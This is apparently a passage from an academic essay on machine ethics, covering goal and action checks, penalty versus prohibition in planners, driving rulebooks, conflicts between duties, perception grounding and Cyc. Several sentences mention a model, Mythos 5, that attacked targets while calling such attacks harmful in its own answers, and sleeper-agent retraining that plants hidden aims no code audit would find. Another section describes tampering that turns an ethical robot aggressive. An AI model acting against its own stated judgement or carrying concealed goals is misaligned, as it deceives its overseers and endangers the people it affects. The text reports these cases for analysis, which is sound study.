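Even BDI agents don't always satisfy Premise 1, although it sounds like a description of them. The cruise-control agent's plan to brake, for example, starts when the agent stops believing that its distance is safe, and needs no prior goal. Many robots also have low-level routines, such as stopping in front of an obstacle, that run whatever the current goal is.

Habits are another exception. Suppose the patrol robot has learned from reward to take corners fast on every patrol. The patrols serve an approved goal, but no goal mentions speed, so the goal check never assesses how fast the robot takes corners.

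A trained policy may have no stored goal to check. Engineers could try to infer one from its behaviour, but the same behaviour may fit two different goals, as with the CoinRun agent. They could also ask a language model to write down its goal and check what it writes. However, Mythos 5 attacked targets under conditions in which it described an attack as harmful in its own answers, so a model may act against a written goal that a checker has approved.

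A check on actions doesn't depend on premise 1 because, like Schneider's monitors, it works regardless of what produced the action. Arkin and colleagues point out that their governor would also work on a purely reactive robot, which responds to its sensors without planning.

### Goals that the check misjudges

The therapy assistant shows how premise 2 can fail. "Protect the patient's location" is normally a good goal, and the check approved it in a case where it left the patient in danger. The assistant should also have had a goal to report the risk, but a check that only accepts or rejects goals can't supply a missing one. The moral advisor can add the missing rule, but only after the failure has happened.

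The robot on the table had a suitable rule but lacked a fact. Its later reversal is also worrying, because a promise to catch the robot was enough to create an exception to the rule about edges. Briggs and Scheutz allow such exceptions, but their published rules include no test of whether the person could or would keep the promise.

Writing better rules is difficult because ethical guidelines are usually abstract. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, argue that engineers can implement such guidelines only in a reduced form, preferably with one clear interpretation. They also cite the "Cake or Death" puzzle, in which an agent is unsure whether killing people or baking them a cake is the ethical choice. Moral philosophers would find this trivial, but a machine lacks the common sense to resolve it unless someone programs that in.

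Computation also limits ethical checks. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) examines the problems a machine would have to solve to follow the main ethical theories, such as predicting consequences or applying general rules. It finds that most lead to intractable problems, where the work can grow too fast for any realistic computer, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This suggests that no check could judge every possible goal correctly. A check for a warehouse robot with a dozen kinds of goal could still be very good, but its designers would have to show that by testing or proof.

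### Harm that the goal does not mention

Premise 3 is the weakest of the four. A hospital robot whose goal is to get a medicine to a ward by noon could take a trolley that another patient needs, or race down a crowded corridor and knock someone over. Taking the trolley would be a wrongful means and the collision would be a side effect, but neither is part of the goal's description.

The principle of double effect, which the smart-home agent applied, depends on this difference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the principle sometimes permits a harm as a foreseen side effect that it would forbid as a means. In the trolley problem, diverting a runaway trolley away from five people kills one person on the other track as a side effect, whereas pushing somebody in front of the trolley uses that person as a means of stopping it. Both actions have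 the goal of saving five people, so a goal check cannot distinguish them.

*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) sets out conditions that a machine could test. They require that the harm not be a means to the benefit, that the agent not intend the harm, and that the benefit be significantly greater than the harm. To test whether a harm is a means, the machine needs information about which effects in the plan cause which others, and it can't get this from the goal.

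A harmful project can also be divided into harmless goals. In a warehouse with two fire exits, for example, someone could tell one robot to stack pallets beside bay 3 and another to park a trolley at door 2. Each goal is ordinary, but together they block both exits. Checking the plans separately doesn't help, since neither plan contains the whole project and each action is ordinary. A check on predicted outcomes could stop the last step if it included a rule against blocking exits and had information about what the other robot had done.

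A defender of premise 3 could insist on fuller descriptions of goals, such as "get the medicine to the ward by noon without taking what others need or hurting anyone". A harmful delivery would then not fit the approved goal. But premise 4 would become harder to establish, because the more a goal's description rules out, the more the engineers have to prove about the agent's plans and actions before they can say that the agent realises the goal.

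### From the goal to the action

An agent can carry out the right goal badly. "Report the risk" is the right goal for the therapy assistant, which carries it out by dialling a number. If the language model gets the number wrong, the call may disclose the patient's location to a stranger. A goal check cannot catch this error because it finishes before the model supplies the number, but GRACE's guard can compare the number with a list of emergency numbers.

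Even if the assistant dials correctly, the report may fail because the line is busy or the assistant names the wrong park. Whether a step belongs to "report the risk" therefore depends partly on what happens next, and Jahn and colleagues accept that the guard's test may be probabilistic at best.

Like the monitor in Schneider's shop, the guard can block an action but can't force one. If the decision module keeps proposing to do nothing, nobody reports the risk. Jahn and colleagues allow the guard to suggest an alternative, but the guard then needs some of the decision module's ability to work out what would help.

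### What the additional checks cost

One reply is to check plans and subgoals as well, so that the check covers wrongful means and foreseeable side effects. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) shows how to extend principles for judging single actions to whole plans. The check then needs a model of what every action does to everyone affected, and it can't detect side effects that the model leaves out. If the agent changes its plan because something unexpected happens, it has to run the check again.

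An ethical check may also take a lot of computing. Pardo and Straßer examine a way of translating norms so that existing planning software can handle them. With n norms, one version of the translation gives the planner 2ⁿ more actions to consider, so twenty norms would add about a million. Their own planners avoid this translation but still have to search through possible plans.

Another reply is to give the agent standing goals of avoidance, such as never entering a person's cell, which apply to everything it plans. The step-by-step norms of Jackson and colleagues work this way. A norm against entering occupied cells covers every delivery, so nobody has to foresee that a particular one might lead the robot through a cell. But people have to specify beforehand what the robot should avoid and where. In their system, the robot uses a laser scanner to recognise where it is, and if it mistakes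 a private room for a corridor, it will apply the wrong norms. A long list of prohibitions may also leave it with no permitted plan, or with duties that conflict.

A guard on actions covers habits, learned policies and mistakes in execution. Its designers have to supply a test that identifies which of the relevant kinds of action each concrete action belongs to, and the test has to run before every action, often within a fraction of a second. The guard may still approve a series of steps that look harmless individually but end in harm. A shield can check further ahead, but only with a model of the environment.

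With these additions, most of the protection comes from the later checks. A goal check is still useful because it lets the agent refuse a project that would be dangerous to interrupt. For an unmanned aircraft, refusing a flight is much better than having a guard block the controls halfway through. An early refusal also gives people a reason they can understand and a chance to change the request. But a goal check doesn't guarantee how the agent will behave once it has accepted a goal.

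### Changing the values in an ethical robot

All these checks assume that the values in the program are the ones its designers intended. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) tested how much would have to change to make an ethical robot behave badly. They used two small humanoid robots, one of which played a human who had to choose between two buttons on the floor without knowing which was correct. The other robot knew and could help.

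About once a second, the helper considered five actions: doing nothing, going to either button, or pointing to either button. For each action it predicted where both robots would end up, assuming that the human would follow its advice. It then scored each robot's final position by the formula

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))),

where d is the distance from the incorrect button. A robot that ends up on the incorrect button scores about 0.08, and one that ends up far from it scores almost 1. The helper chose the action with the highest overall value, and one line of code defined that value:

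| Version | Value of an action | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | The human's score | Points out the correct button when the human heads for the wrong one |
| Competitive | The helper's own score | Goes to the correct button itself, whatever the human does |
| Aggressive | Minus the human's score | Points to the wrong button when the human heads for the correct one |

To help someone, a robot has to predict what they will do and what would be good for them, and it can use the same predictions to exploit or harm them. Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that building ethical robots also makes unethical ones easier to build. They consider requiring each robot to authenticate its rules with a secure server and disabling any robot that fails the check. They think this is feasible but unlikely to stop determined designers or hackers, so they call for regulation and legislation.

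The game was simple and changing a sign in a program is easy, but the experiment shows that a working ethical check is no evidence about what the same machine will do after somebody edits its program.

A defender of explicit values can reply that a single line is also easy to inspect. An auditor can read it, and a developer can program the robot not to start if the line differs from an approved version. Charisi and colleagues see an advantage in symbolic methods because people can settle the ethical theory before building the system and verify the system before using it. Arkin's design also requires special two-key permission to change the stored laws of war. A developer can give a language model harmful aims by retraining it, as Hubinger and colleagues did with their sleeper agents, but an auditor could not find that change by reading the code.

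This helps against careless updates and tampering by outsiders. It helps much less against a manufacturer that writes the values and holds both keys, unless someone independent can inspect the robot.

Protecting the values isn't enough either, because the helper applies them using information from the rest of the program. Suppose an attacker leaves the value line alone but tells the helper that the wrong button is the correct one. The helper will now point to the wrong button when the human heads for the correct one, and won't interfere when the human heads for the wrong one. It then behaves exactly like the aggressive robot, but an auditor who reads the value line will find it unchanged.

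## Prohibitions, costs and conflicts between rules

Even if nobody tampers with an agent's values, its designers have to decide how binding each rule is. They can forbid a breach outright, or attach a cost to it and let the agent weigh that cost against what it would gain. Even a very large cost works differently from a prohibition when harm is possible but not certain, or when every available option breaks a rule.

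### How large a penalty would have to be

Suppose the patrol robot can save two moves by cutting a blind corner, and its designers have set the penalty for hitting somebody at a million moves. An agent that weighs costs cuts the corner if

pc < g,

where p is the probability of a collision, c the penalty and g the gain. Here it accepts any risk below two in a million. A fleet that comes to such corners a million times a day could hit up to two people a day with every robot working as designed. A penalty of a billion would lower the accepted risk to two in a billion, but every finite penalty leaves some risks that the agent will take. The accepted risk also rises with the gain. With the penalty at a million, a robot that could save 5,000 moves would accept a 1-in-200 chance of hitting someone.

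A finite penalty can have the same effect as a prohibition if the gains and the risks have known limits. If no breach can gain more than G, and every risk is either zero or at least q, then any penalty above G/q makes the agent choose a risk-free option whenever it has one. In Jones and Wray's simulated warehouse, a robot that enters an occupied cell is certain to disturb the person, so q is 1 and the penalty only has to exceed the reward the robot would lose by taking the longest detour. In a real warehouse, the smallest nonzero risk is unknown, so G/q can't be calculated.

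Whether a penalty enforces a limit depends on its shape as well as its weight. Suppose a car gains 2 points for every metre it goes over a line. A penalty of w points per metre keeps it behind the line once w is above 2. If the penalty is instead w times the square of the distance x, the net penalty is wx² − 2x, which is lowest at x = 1/w. A weight of 100 leaves the car a centimetre over the line. A larger weight shrinks the breach but never eliminates it, because the penalty for a small enough breach is always less than the gain. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, proved that squared penalties have this defect in a broad class of planning problems whenever crossing the limit brings an advantage.

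A complete ban on risk is too strict. Any robot that moves near people has some chance of hitting one, so a robot that may take no risk would have to stay still. Engineers can instead forbid any action whose risk is above a fixed threshold. Small risks still add up over many decisions, but a larger gain can't justify exceeding the threshold.

### The warehouse patrol

Jones and Wray compared the two ways of coding the courtesy norm in an easy and a hard layout. In the easy layout, the robot can get around people with a short detour, and the planner with a penalty takes it if the penalty is above 4. In the hard layout, the detour is longer and the penalty has to be above 8.

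In the hard layout, the robot needs 30 moves to complete the patrol while going around everybody. If it has to finish in 29, it can't both avoid people and complete the patrol. The results below use Soar's decision cycles to measure computation.

| Layout | Planner | Decision cycles | Avoided people | Completed patrol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Prohibition | 5,055 | yes | yes |
| Easy | Penalty of 2 | 587 | no | yes |
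| Easy | Penalty of 9 | 5,915 | yes | yes |
| Easy | Penalty of 2, with review | 6,928 | yes | yes |
| Hard | Prohibition | 3,639 | yes, by not moving | no |
| Hard | Penalty of 5 | 1,448 | no | yes |
| Hard | Penalty of 9 | 14,654 | no | yes |
| Hard | Prohibition, with one exception | 3,913 | no | yes |

In the easy layout, the prohibition needed less computation than a penalty of 9 because the planner never extended a route through a person. In the hard layout, the agent with the prohibition found no legal plan and did not move.

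With a penalty of 9, the robot should have gone around, but it still disturbed a person, presumably because the detour didn't fit within the move limit. It also took ten times as many cycles to settle on this behavior as it did with a penalty of 5. A penalty only ranks the options, so when every remaining option involves a breach, the agent carries out the highest-ranked one, however large the penalty.

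Jones and Wray then gave each planner a way to reconsider. If the agent with a low penalty has moves to spare and its plan enters occupied cells, it plans again with a penalty of 5 and keeps the new plan if that plan still completes the patrol. If the prohibiting agent finds no plan, it may disturb one person. This exception let it finish the patrol in the hard layout.

### What remains after an exception

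Without the exception, the planner never chooses a route through a cell it believes to be occupied. The exception allows such a route only after the planner fails to find a legal one that completes the patrol in time. An engineer could still verify this weaker guarantee, but whether the robot disturbs anyone now depends on settings unrelated to courtesy, such as the move limit. If the shortest legal route takes 30 moves, a manager who cuts the limit from 30 to 29 allows the robot to walk through somebody's space, even though the norm hasn't changed.

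The robot may also fail to find a legal route that exists, because it plans over only the part of the room it can observe, and one version of Jones and Wray's search stops when time runs out. A slow processor or a mistaken belief about a crate could therefore trigger the exception. If the agent may disturb one more person each time planning fails, the number of people it may disturb has no fixed limit.

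Most people would probably want this for a rule of courtesy, but it would be unacceptable for a rule against running people over. In that case, the robot should stay put and report that it can't finish. Designers therefore need to settle which rules the agent may relax, for whose benefit, and by how much.

### Searching only among acceptable policies

Engineers would rather discover an impossible patrol before the robot is standing in the warehouse. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, offer a way to do this. Their planner looks for the policy π that will

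maximise V(π) subject to ρ(π),

where V(π) is the expected total reward for the task and ρ, the moral principle, is a test that a policy either passes or fails. Because the test applies to the whole policy, it covers what an action may lead to many steps later. An ethical governor of Arkin's kind considers only the next step.

One form of the principle lists forbidden states and rejects any policy that could enter them. Another assigns a penalty to each neglected duty and sets a tolerance τ for the expected total penalty, much like the average-cost limits in constrained reinforcement learning. A third allows only actions that a chosen exemplar took in the same situation.

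To find the best acceptable policy, the planner works with the numbers μ(s, a), each of which is the expected number of times the agent will take action a in situation s, with later times counting for less. If T(s, a, f) is the probability that the action leads to a forbidden state f, the planner requires

T(s, a, f) · μ(s, a) = 0

for every s, a and f. An action with any chance of leading to f must then have μ = 0, so the agent never takes it, whatever the reward. These conditions are linear, so a standard optimisation method either finds the best policy or establishes that no policy passes. In the second case, the developer has to change the model or the rules.

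Svegliato and colleagues call the loss in task value the price of morality. They measured it on three simulated car journeys, where the reward depends on travel time. Forbidding speeds above the limit reduced task value by 15% to 20%. Also forbidding normal speed among many pedestrians raised the loss to between 21% and 28%. With duties, the loss was 16% to 24% under a strict tolerance and 7% to 19% under a loose one. The largest loss, 94% on one journey, came from a principle that made the car imitate cautious drivers who also avoided highways and places full of students.

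In *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein varied the tolerance in a lane-merging task and found that the best policy sometimes changed while the performance lost to ethical compliance stayed the same. A developer who monitors only that loss could miss a change in how the car treats other drivers.

Keeping the rule separate from the reward also reduced mistakes in a small user study. Seven planning and robotics experts had to limit a car to an average of at most one mild breach per trip and prevent it from ever driving fast among many pedestrians. When they stated this as a separate constraint, all their policies complied and were optimal. Most of the policies they produced by editing the reward were either too aggressive or needlessly slow, and this method took an average of 45 minutes, compared with 24 for the separate constraint.

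The method is limited by what its model includes. Svegliato and colleagues give the example of a car whose rules cover pedestrians but not wildlife. In situations the model leaves out, the car may still have no acceptable option.

### Ranking the rules

A car that can't stop in time can't choose to stay put. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) therefore describes a system, designed for the self-driving company nuTonomy, that prohibits no outcome and has the car look for the least bad one. Each rule gives every possible outcome a score for how badly it breaks the rule, with 0 for full compliance. A speed rule might count the seconds spent above the limit, and a rule against harming people might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

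A rulebook puts these rules in order of priority. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more severely than y does, there is a higher-priority rule that x violates less severely. If a car can avoid an obstacle only by crossing a double line, it crosses, because the rule against collisions ranks above the rule about lines. The order doesn't have to rank every pair of rules. Regulators might leave open whether keeping clear of a parked car matters more than staying in lane, and each manufacturer could then decide.

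If a single rule ranks above all the others, the car violates it as little as its available options allow. This holds whatever the lower rules contain, so Censi and colleagues are willing to learn some of them from data. Like ETHAN's guarantee of choosing the least unethical plan, this guarantee does not limit how bad the chosen outcome may be.

A strict order also ignores how large each violation is. In one of their experiments, two vehicles suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and moved slowly towards a car doing 9.5 metres per second with limited brakes. When all collisions counted alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down before the impact. When collisions for which the car was at fault ranked above those caused by others, it stayed in its lane so that it would not be at fault, and hit the oncoming vehicle there at a higher speed.

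Small differences in risk cause a similar problem. If one route has a collision risk of 1.0 in a billion and another 1.1 in a billion, a strict order prefers the first even if it takes an hour longer. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, replaces each rule's score with

max{ρ − γ, 0},

where ρ is a measure of the risk of breaking the rule and γ is a threshold. If γ is one in a hundred million, both routes score 0 for collisions and travel time can decide between them. The measure can be an average, a worst case or the average of the worst few per cent, and each rule can have its own. The order stays strict above the threshold, so somebody has to choose how much risk counts as none.

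Following a strict order exactly takes a lot of computation, since the planner has to minimise breaches one level at a time and may replan up to a hundred times a second. Many planners instead minimise a single weighted sum, with much larger weights for higher levels, such as 100, 10 and 1. To reproduce the strict order, each weight has to outweigh whatever the car could gain by breaking that rule, and Hajieghrary and colleagues found that the ratios between levels don't ensure this. In some simulated driving situations, the weight on comfort had to be at least about 89, while the usual setting gave it 10. Weights that reproduced the strict order at one moment typically failed to do so by the next planning step.

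The right order of rules can depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a driving benchmark, notes that an ambulance on duty may put progress above the rules of the road and drive against traffic. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a framework that attaches exceptions to each rule, such as permission to cross a solid line, with caution, to pass a stalled vehicle. The number of rules also grows quickly. Censi and colleagues used about 15 rules for driving in a limited area and estimated that Massachusetts or Singapore would need about 200, including one against scaring farm animals.

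### Conflicts that a ranking leaves open

Jones, Wray and Laird (2026) sort conflicts by their cause in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*. The examples here apply these types of conflict to a warehouse.

| Type | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Infeasibility | Two rules contradict each other | "Keep door 2 open" and "keep door 2 shut" |
| Incommensurability | The rules protect values with no common unit | A worker's privacy against the safety of the cargo |
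| Resource contention | Two duties need the same time or space | Two alarms at opposite ends of the building |
| Causal preclusion | Meeting one rule makes another impossible | Closing a fire door cuts off the patrol route |
| Epistemic uncertainty | The agent lacks a fact | Somebody may be behind the crates |
| Probabilistic uncertainty | Chance affects the outcome | A person may step into the aisle |

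Designers can find many contradictions between rules by examining the rules themselves, and Jones and colleagues accept that rulebooks help with these. The other types of conflict mostly arise when coherent rules are applied to a particular situation. Jones and colleagues argue that neither training nor rule design can remove all such conflicts beforehand, because an open environment produces too many combinations.

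This argument is plausible but is not a proof, and they concede that existing methods will often be enough in closed domains. A model checker could search a small warehouse for every state in which two duties conflict, but no comparable list of states exists for the sea or public roads.

One simulation by Jones and colleagues involves an autonomous ship with an urgent order to return to base. When it is 20 nautical miles from port, it learns that a sailor fell overboard somewhere between 5 and 15 miles back. It has enough fuel to go back about 10 miles and still reach port. They ran 1,000 cases with policies that gave different weights to the rescue and the order, and with different safety margins for fuel.

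Under some weightings that appeared to strike a good balance, the ship sometimes turned for home after it had spotted the sailor, which the totals did not show. People commonly treat rescue as a duty once they can see the person in danger, and a weight on "rescues" in general doesn't capture this. A policy of turning back early, unless a rescue had begun, did almost as well on both counts and never abandoned anyone in sight. Jones and colleagues relied on published work about this norm and did not ask people to judge the cases.

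In another simulation, pirates attack four merchant ships at once, and a naval ship with a standing order to stop pirate attacks can reach only one in time. The conflict is between four instances of the same duty, so ranking rules by priority can't resolve it. The options tie because the agent leaves three attacks unanswered whichever ship it protects.

To break the tie, the agent needs facts that the duty doesn't mention. Suppose the pirates will succeed unless the naval ship arrives in time. A tanker would bring a ransom of $10 million, but the naval ship has only a 20% chance of reaching it in time, so going there saves $2 million on average. Going to a container ship with a $4 million ransom and an 80% chance saves an average of $3.2 million. Going to the nearest ship, with a $1 million ransom and a 95% chance, saves an average of $0.95 million. In 1,000 runs, choosing by expected savings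 did better than choosing the closest ship or the highest ransom.

A rule in a rulebook could score ransom lost instead of the number of attacks, which would break the tie. But this puts the weighing inside the rule. Somebody has to decide beforehand that ransom is the right measure, even though it gives no weight to the crews.

The figures can also become outdated. In a variation, a memo from command reports that more merchant ships now carry water cannons and can defend themselves. An agent that ignored the memo wasted its protection on some of these ships. But an agent that changes its estimates whenever a message arrives is easy to deceive, so agents also have to judge the source of a message. Jones and colleagues contrast the memo with a random post on social media.

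Sometimes the best way to resolve a conflict between duties is to find a new option that serves both. If the ship must deal with pirates while an unidentified object drifts nearby, it can send a drone to mark the object with a beacon and inspect it later. Ranking the two duties would mean neglecting one of them unnecessarily.

### Who decides when the rules run out

*Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (Sileno and Zurek, 2026) proposes a single framework for these methods. It treats norms as constraints that determine which actions are acceptable, and values as objectives to pursue within those constraints. In each situation, the agent takes the acceptable action with the highest value. If no action is acceptable, the agent faces an unresolved conflict. This happens more often if the agent may do only what its norms explicitly permit or require, like a robot that must prove an action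 permissible before taking it.

When the region is empty, another function uses the agent's values to decide which norms to override in that situation. Sileno and Zurek suggest that overriding a norm might require the harm avoided to exceed a critical threshold. This approach is more flexible than a fixed order, such as GRACE's priorities among reasons, but it brings back the weighing that the constraints were meant to exclude, so a wrong estimate of harm can lead the agent to override a norm. The framework is a conceptual sketch with no implementation or tests.

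Sileno and Zurek note that when the given priorities don't settle a conflict, the usual recourse is to ask a person. The prototype Soar agent in Wray, Jones and Laird (2023), *Computational-level Analysis of Constraint Compliance for General Intelligence*, can already ask its instructor for help in deciding what to do next. But there isn't always time to ask. In an example from the same paper, another car cuts off a driver in heavy traffic, leaving the driver too close to the car ahead. The driver should probably rebuild the gap slowly, since braking hard could cause a crash, but can't stop to get permission to break the rule on following distance in the meantime.

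The methods leave different guarantees, all of them limited to what the agent believes about its situation:

| Method | What the designer can still guarantee | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition without exceptions | The agent never chooses a forbidden action | It may have no permitted action left |
| Fixed priorities | The agent breaks the top rule no more than its options force it to | Ties within one rule, and no regard for amounts |
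| Weighing | The chosen option has the best expected total under the given weights | A large gain or a small risk can justify any breach |
| Asking a person | The agent commits no breach without approval | The agent must be able to wait safely for an answer |

Asking a person is only as good a safeguard as that person's judgement, and waiting for an answer can do harm. The patrol robot can stop in an aisle for ten minutes while a supervisor considers the problem. The naval ship has at most half an hour before the attacks are over, and the car in the collision experiment has little more than a second.

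Designers can use different methods for different rules. They could forbid the patrol robot from taking any action whose risk of injuring someone exceeds a fixed threshold, rank finishing the patrol above courtesy, weigh the remaining options by distance, and have the robot stop and call a supervisor when it finds no permitted route. The strongest guarantee would then cover only the rule about injury, and only where a stationary robot endangers nobody.

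## Perception, missing rules and the limits of hand-written knowledge

A rule against endangering people protects somebody only if the robot has detected them. "Person in cell 14" is an entry in the patrol robot's memory, and something has to add it when a person enters the cell and remove it when they leave. Researchers call the link between the symbol and the person "grounding". A model checker starts from the entries and works out what the program will do with them, but it does not examine their grounding.

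In most robots today, a neural network links sensor data to symbols, because people can't write rules for doing this. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, point out that even a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels is too complex for a purely logical description. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible images of that size, a number with 78 digits, and nobody could list the ones that show a person. A proof about a symbolic robot therefore usually assumes that a learned component works correctly, and the evidence for that comes from tests.

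### A proof with a faulty detector

Suppose a model checker has proved that the robot never enters a cell it believes to be occupied. Its detector misses one person in 10,000 encounters, where an encounter means that somebody is standing in the next cell on the route. At 500 encounters a day, the expected number of misses is

500 × 1/10,000 = 0.05 per day,

so the robot enters an occupied cell about once in 20 days. The theorem is still true, because each time the robot believed that the cell was empty.

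The engineers would need a miss rate of about one in 1.8 million to bring this down to once in ten years. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence takes about 5.5 million encounters without a miss, or 30 years of patrols by one robot. The proof is still useful because it rules out the planner's choices as the cause, so the engineers know to work on the detector.

The average also doesn't show when the misses happen. Detectors tend to fail in conditions that were rare in their training data. If 1% of encounters involve somebody crouching in poor light, and the detector misses one in 100 of these people and nobody else, the overall rate is still one in 10,000. But on a stocktaking day, when people crouch at dim lower shelves all day, the robot would enter about five occupied cells.

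Looking again helps less when a detector's misses cluster. If a detector missed people in one image out of ten, and its misses were independent, it would miss somebody in four consecutive images only once in 10,000 times. But a person who is crouching in the dark in the first image is probably still crouching in the dark in the fourth. A second sensor helps more if it fails for different reasons. A laser scanner, for example, doesn't need light, though its beam may pass over somebody lying on the floor.

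Turning an image into a symbol also loses information. Detectors typically output a probability, and the program adds "person" to memory only if that probability is above some threshold. With a threshold of 50%, a cell that has a 40% chance of containing a person is recorded as empty, so the rule about occupied cells doesn't apply. Engineers can lower the threshold to 1%, but the robot may then mistake objects such as hanging coats for people and stop too often to finish its patrol.

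### What an action leaves unchanged

Even with perfect sensors, the robot needs rules about how the world works. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem, which is how to state what an action leaves unchanged. A rule might state that after the robot moves a crate to bay 3, the crate is in bay 3. In ordinary logic, that rule doesn't establish whether the lights are still on or aisle 5 is still clear. With 50 actions and 1,000 facts, engineers could need almost 50,000 extra statements, such as "moving a crate does not switch off the lights". Planning programs usually avoid this by assuming that a fact stays true unless a rule states that the action changes it.

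The default fails when an action has an indirect effect that nobody wrote down. If the crate was holding a fire door open, the door swings shut when the robot moves the crate, but the robot updates only the crate's position and keeps the entry "door 2 is open". A rule against closing fire doors wouldn't stop the robot, because in its model the door stays open. Engineers can add a rule about doors and the things that prop them open, but that rule won't cover other indirect effects, such as a ladder falling when the crate supporting it is moved.

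Facts also change when the robot does nothing. Douglas Lenat, who founded the common-sense project Cyc, and Gary Marcus discuss this in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023). In their example, someone who learns that a person owns a house can infer how likely that person is to have owned it two years ago, or to own it in three years. A program can do the same if each kind of fact has a curve for how fast confidence in it falls, with allowances for events such as a divorce. In a warehouse, "there is a wall here" might stay reliable for decades and "cell 14 is empty" for a second. If the designers let the second entry last a minute, the robot could drive into somebody it would have detected by looking again.

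### Exceptions that nobody listed

The qualification problem is that nobody can list everything that could defeat a rule. For example, a rule might say that a robot stops within half a metre of braking. Engineers can write in exceptions for a wet floor or a heavy load, but the rule also fails if shrink-wrap has caught under the wheels. A model checker treats the rule as exact unless someone has stated the exceptions, so the list of assumptions behind a proof is never certain to be complete. With the rescue robot, the proof failed until Dennis and colleagues assumed that the person stays still. The failure exposed that assumption because their model included people who move, but a checker can't expose an exception that is missing from the model.

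Cyc handles exceptions by treating almost every rule as true only by default. For example, teachers are typically sedentary, but gym teachers are an exception, and a particular gym teacher may be an exception to that. When rules conflict, Cyc gathers the arguments for and against each answer and gives priority to the more specific ones. Lenat and Marcus put "theorem proving" in quotation marks when they describe this, because the result is a strong argument rather than a guaranteed truth.

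Small chances of error add up over a long argument, and Cyc often produces arguments of a hundred steps. If each step is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, all hundred are right only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure is about 90%. Designers therefore have to choose between exact rules, which support proofs but leave out exceptions, and default rules, which allow for exceptions but support only arguments that a new fact can overturn.

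### Words that need judgement

Lenat and Marcus show how complicated a principle against causing harm can be, using the example of a doctor who causes sharp pain by snapping a dislocated shoulder back into place. Defining harm as pain or injury would forbid the treatment. Adding "unless it benefits the patient and the patient agrees" would permit it, but other cases remain hard.

Suppose a nurse asks a care robot to hold a confused patient's arm still during an injection. The patient agreed to the treatment that morning but is now pulling away and may not understand what is happening. Whether holding the arm counts as harm depends on how firmly the robot grips, whether the injection can wait and how far the morning's consent still applies. People who know the patient well might disagree. To prove that the robot never harms anyone, engineers would need a formula for "harm" that settles this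 case beforehand, and the formula might settle it wrongly. For similar reasons, code can't enforce every requirement in a company's policies.

Dennis and Fisher accept that "always does the right thing" is sometimes impossible to formalise, because people disagree about the answers to many dilemmas. They look for two narrower kinds of property. One is that the program applies its ethical theory correctly, for instance by always choosing the least unethical option according to that theory. The other is that it gives the right answer when the answer is clear. For example, a smart home should always evacuate people in a fire, day or night.

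The smart home's ethical program was small, but its developers still couldn't agree on how to fix it when it would not evacuate in the dark. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a later consequence of the lights being on, so that using electricity no longer counts as a means of escape.

### The same gaps in learned systems

Learned systems share the perception problem. A trained policy that steers by camera can also miss somebody crouching in the dark. It has no separate entry for "person", so engineers find it harder to tell whether it failed to detect someone or detected them and drove on. But it doesn't have to reduce an image to a yes or a no, and it can learn to slow down when the image is unclear. A symbolic robot can do this too if its designers have it store the probability that a person is present and write rules for using it.

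Missing knowledge is much less of a problem for a large language model. Its training text contains many descriptions of doors, wedges and ladders, so it can usually predict what will happen when somebody moves the crate without a hand-written rule. It can also distinguish resetting a shoulder from twisting an arm, and list the considerations that matter in the care robot's case. But nobody can list what the model has failed to learn, and a model that judges a situation correctly may still act badly, as Mythos 5's attacks showed.

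A symbolic agent can detect when it has no relevant rule, which is an advantage over a neural network. Soar reaches an impasse if no rule proposes an operator, and designers can make the robot stop and call for help when this happens. A neural network produces an output for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training. The symbolic agent loses its advantage when a rule applies but lacks an exception. When the robot moved the crate from the fire door, all its rules matched normally, so nothing prompted it to stop.

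### Forty years of Cyc

Lenat began Cyc in 1984 to write down the common sense that other programs lacked. Lenat (1995) gives as examples the rules that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is also a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

The team found such rules by looking for what writers leave out. If a writer says that a horse entered a barn while its head was still wet, readers know that "its" refers to the horse, because horses have heads and barns don't. A team member would write this fact down, generalise it to something like "animals have heads", and check that the general rule was still true by default before adding it to Cyc.

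By 2023 Cyc had taken about 2,000 person-years of work. Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) puts the total at about 30 million assertions and $200 million, or less than $7 an assertion. At that price, the main obstacle was not knowing how many rules would be enough. Lenat had predicted that a large enough store of knowledge would let Cyc learn by reading and running its own experiments, but Liu concludes that this breakthrough never came. Lenat and Marcus acknowledged that Cyc's knowledge was often not deep or broad enough.

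Speed was another difficulty. Lenat's team wanted a logical language that could express nearly anything people say, including what one person believes about another person's plans, but a general theorem prover for such a language is extremely slow. Cyc came to rely on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, such as one that balances chemical equations, and kept the general prover as a last resort. The team switched the general prover off after more than a million queries in a row had reached it and timed out. Checking the BDI agents in the published proofs could take days, even though they had small programs and few inputs. Broader knowledge in a richer language makes an agent more capable, but it also makes proofs about the agent harder.

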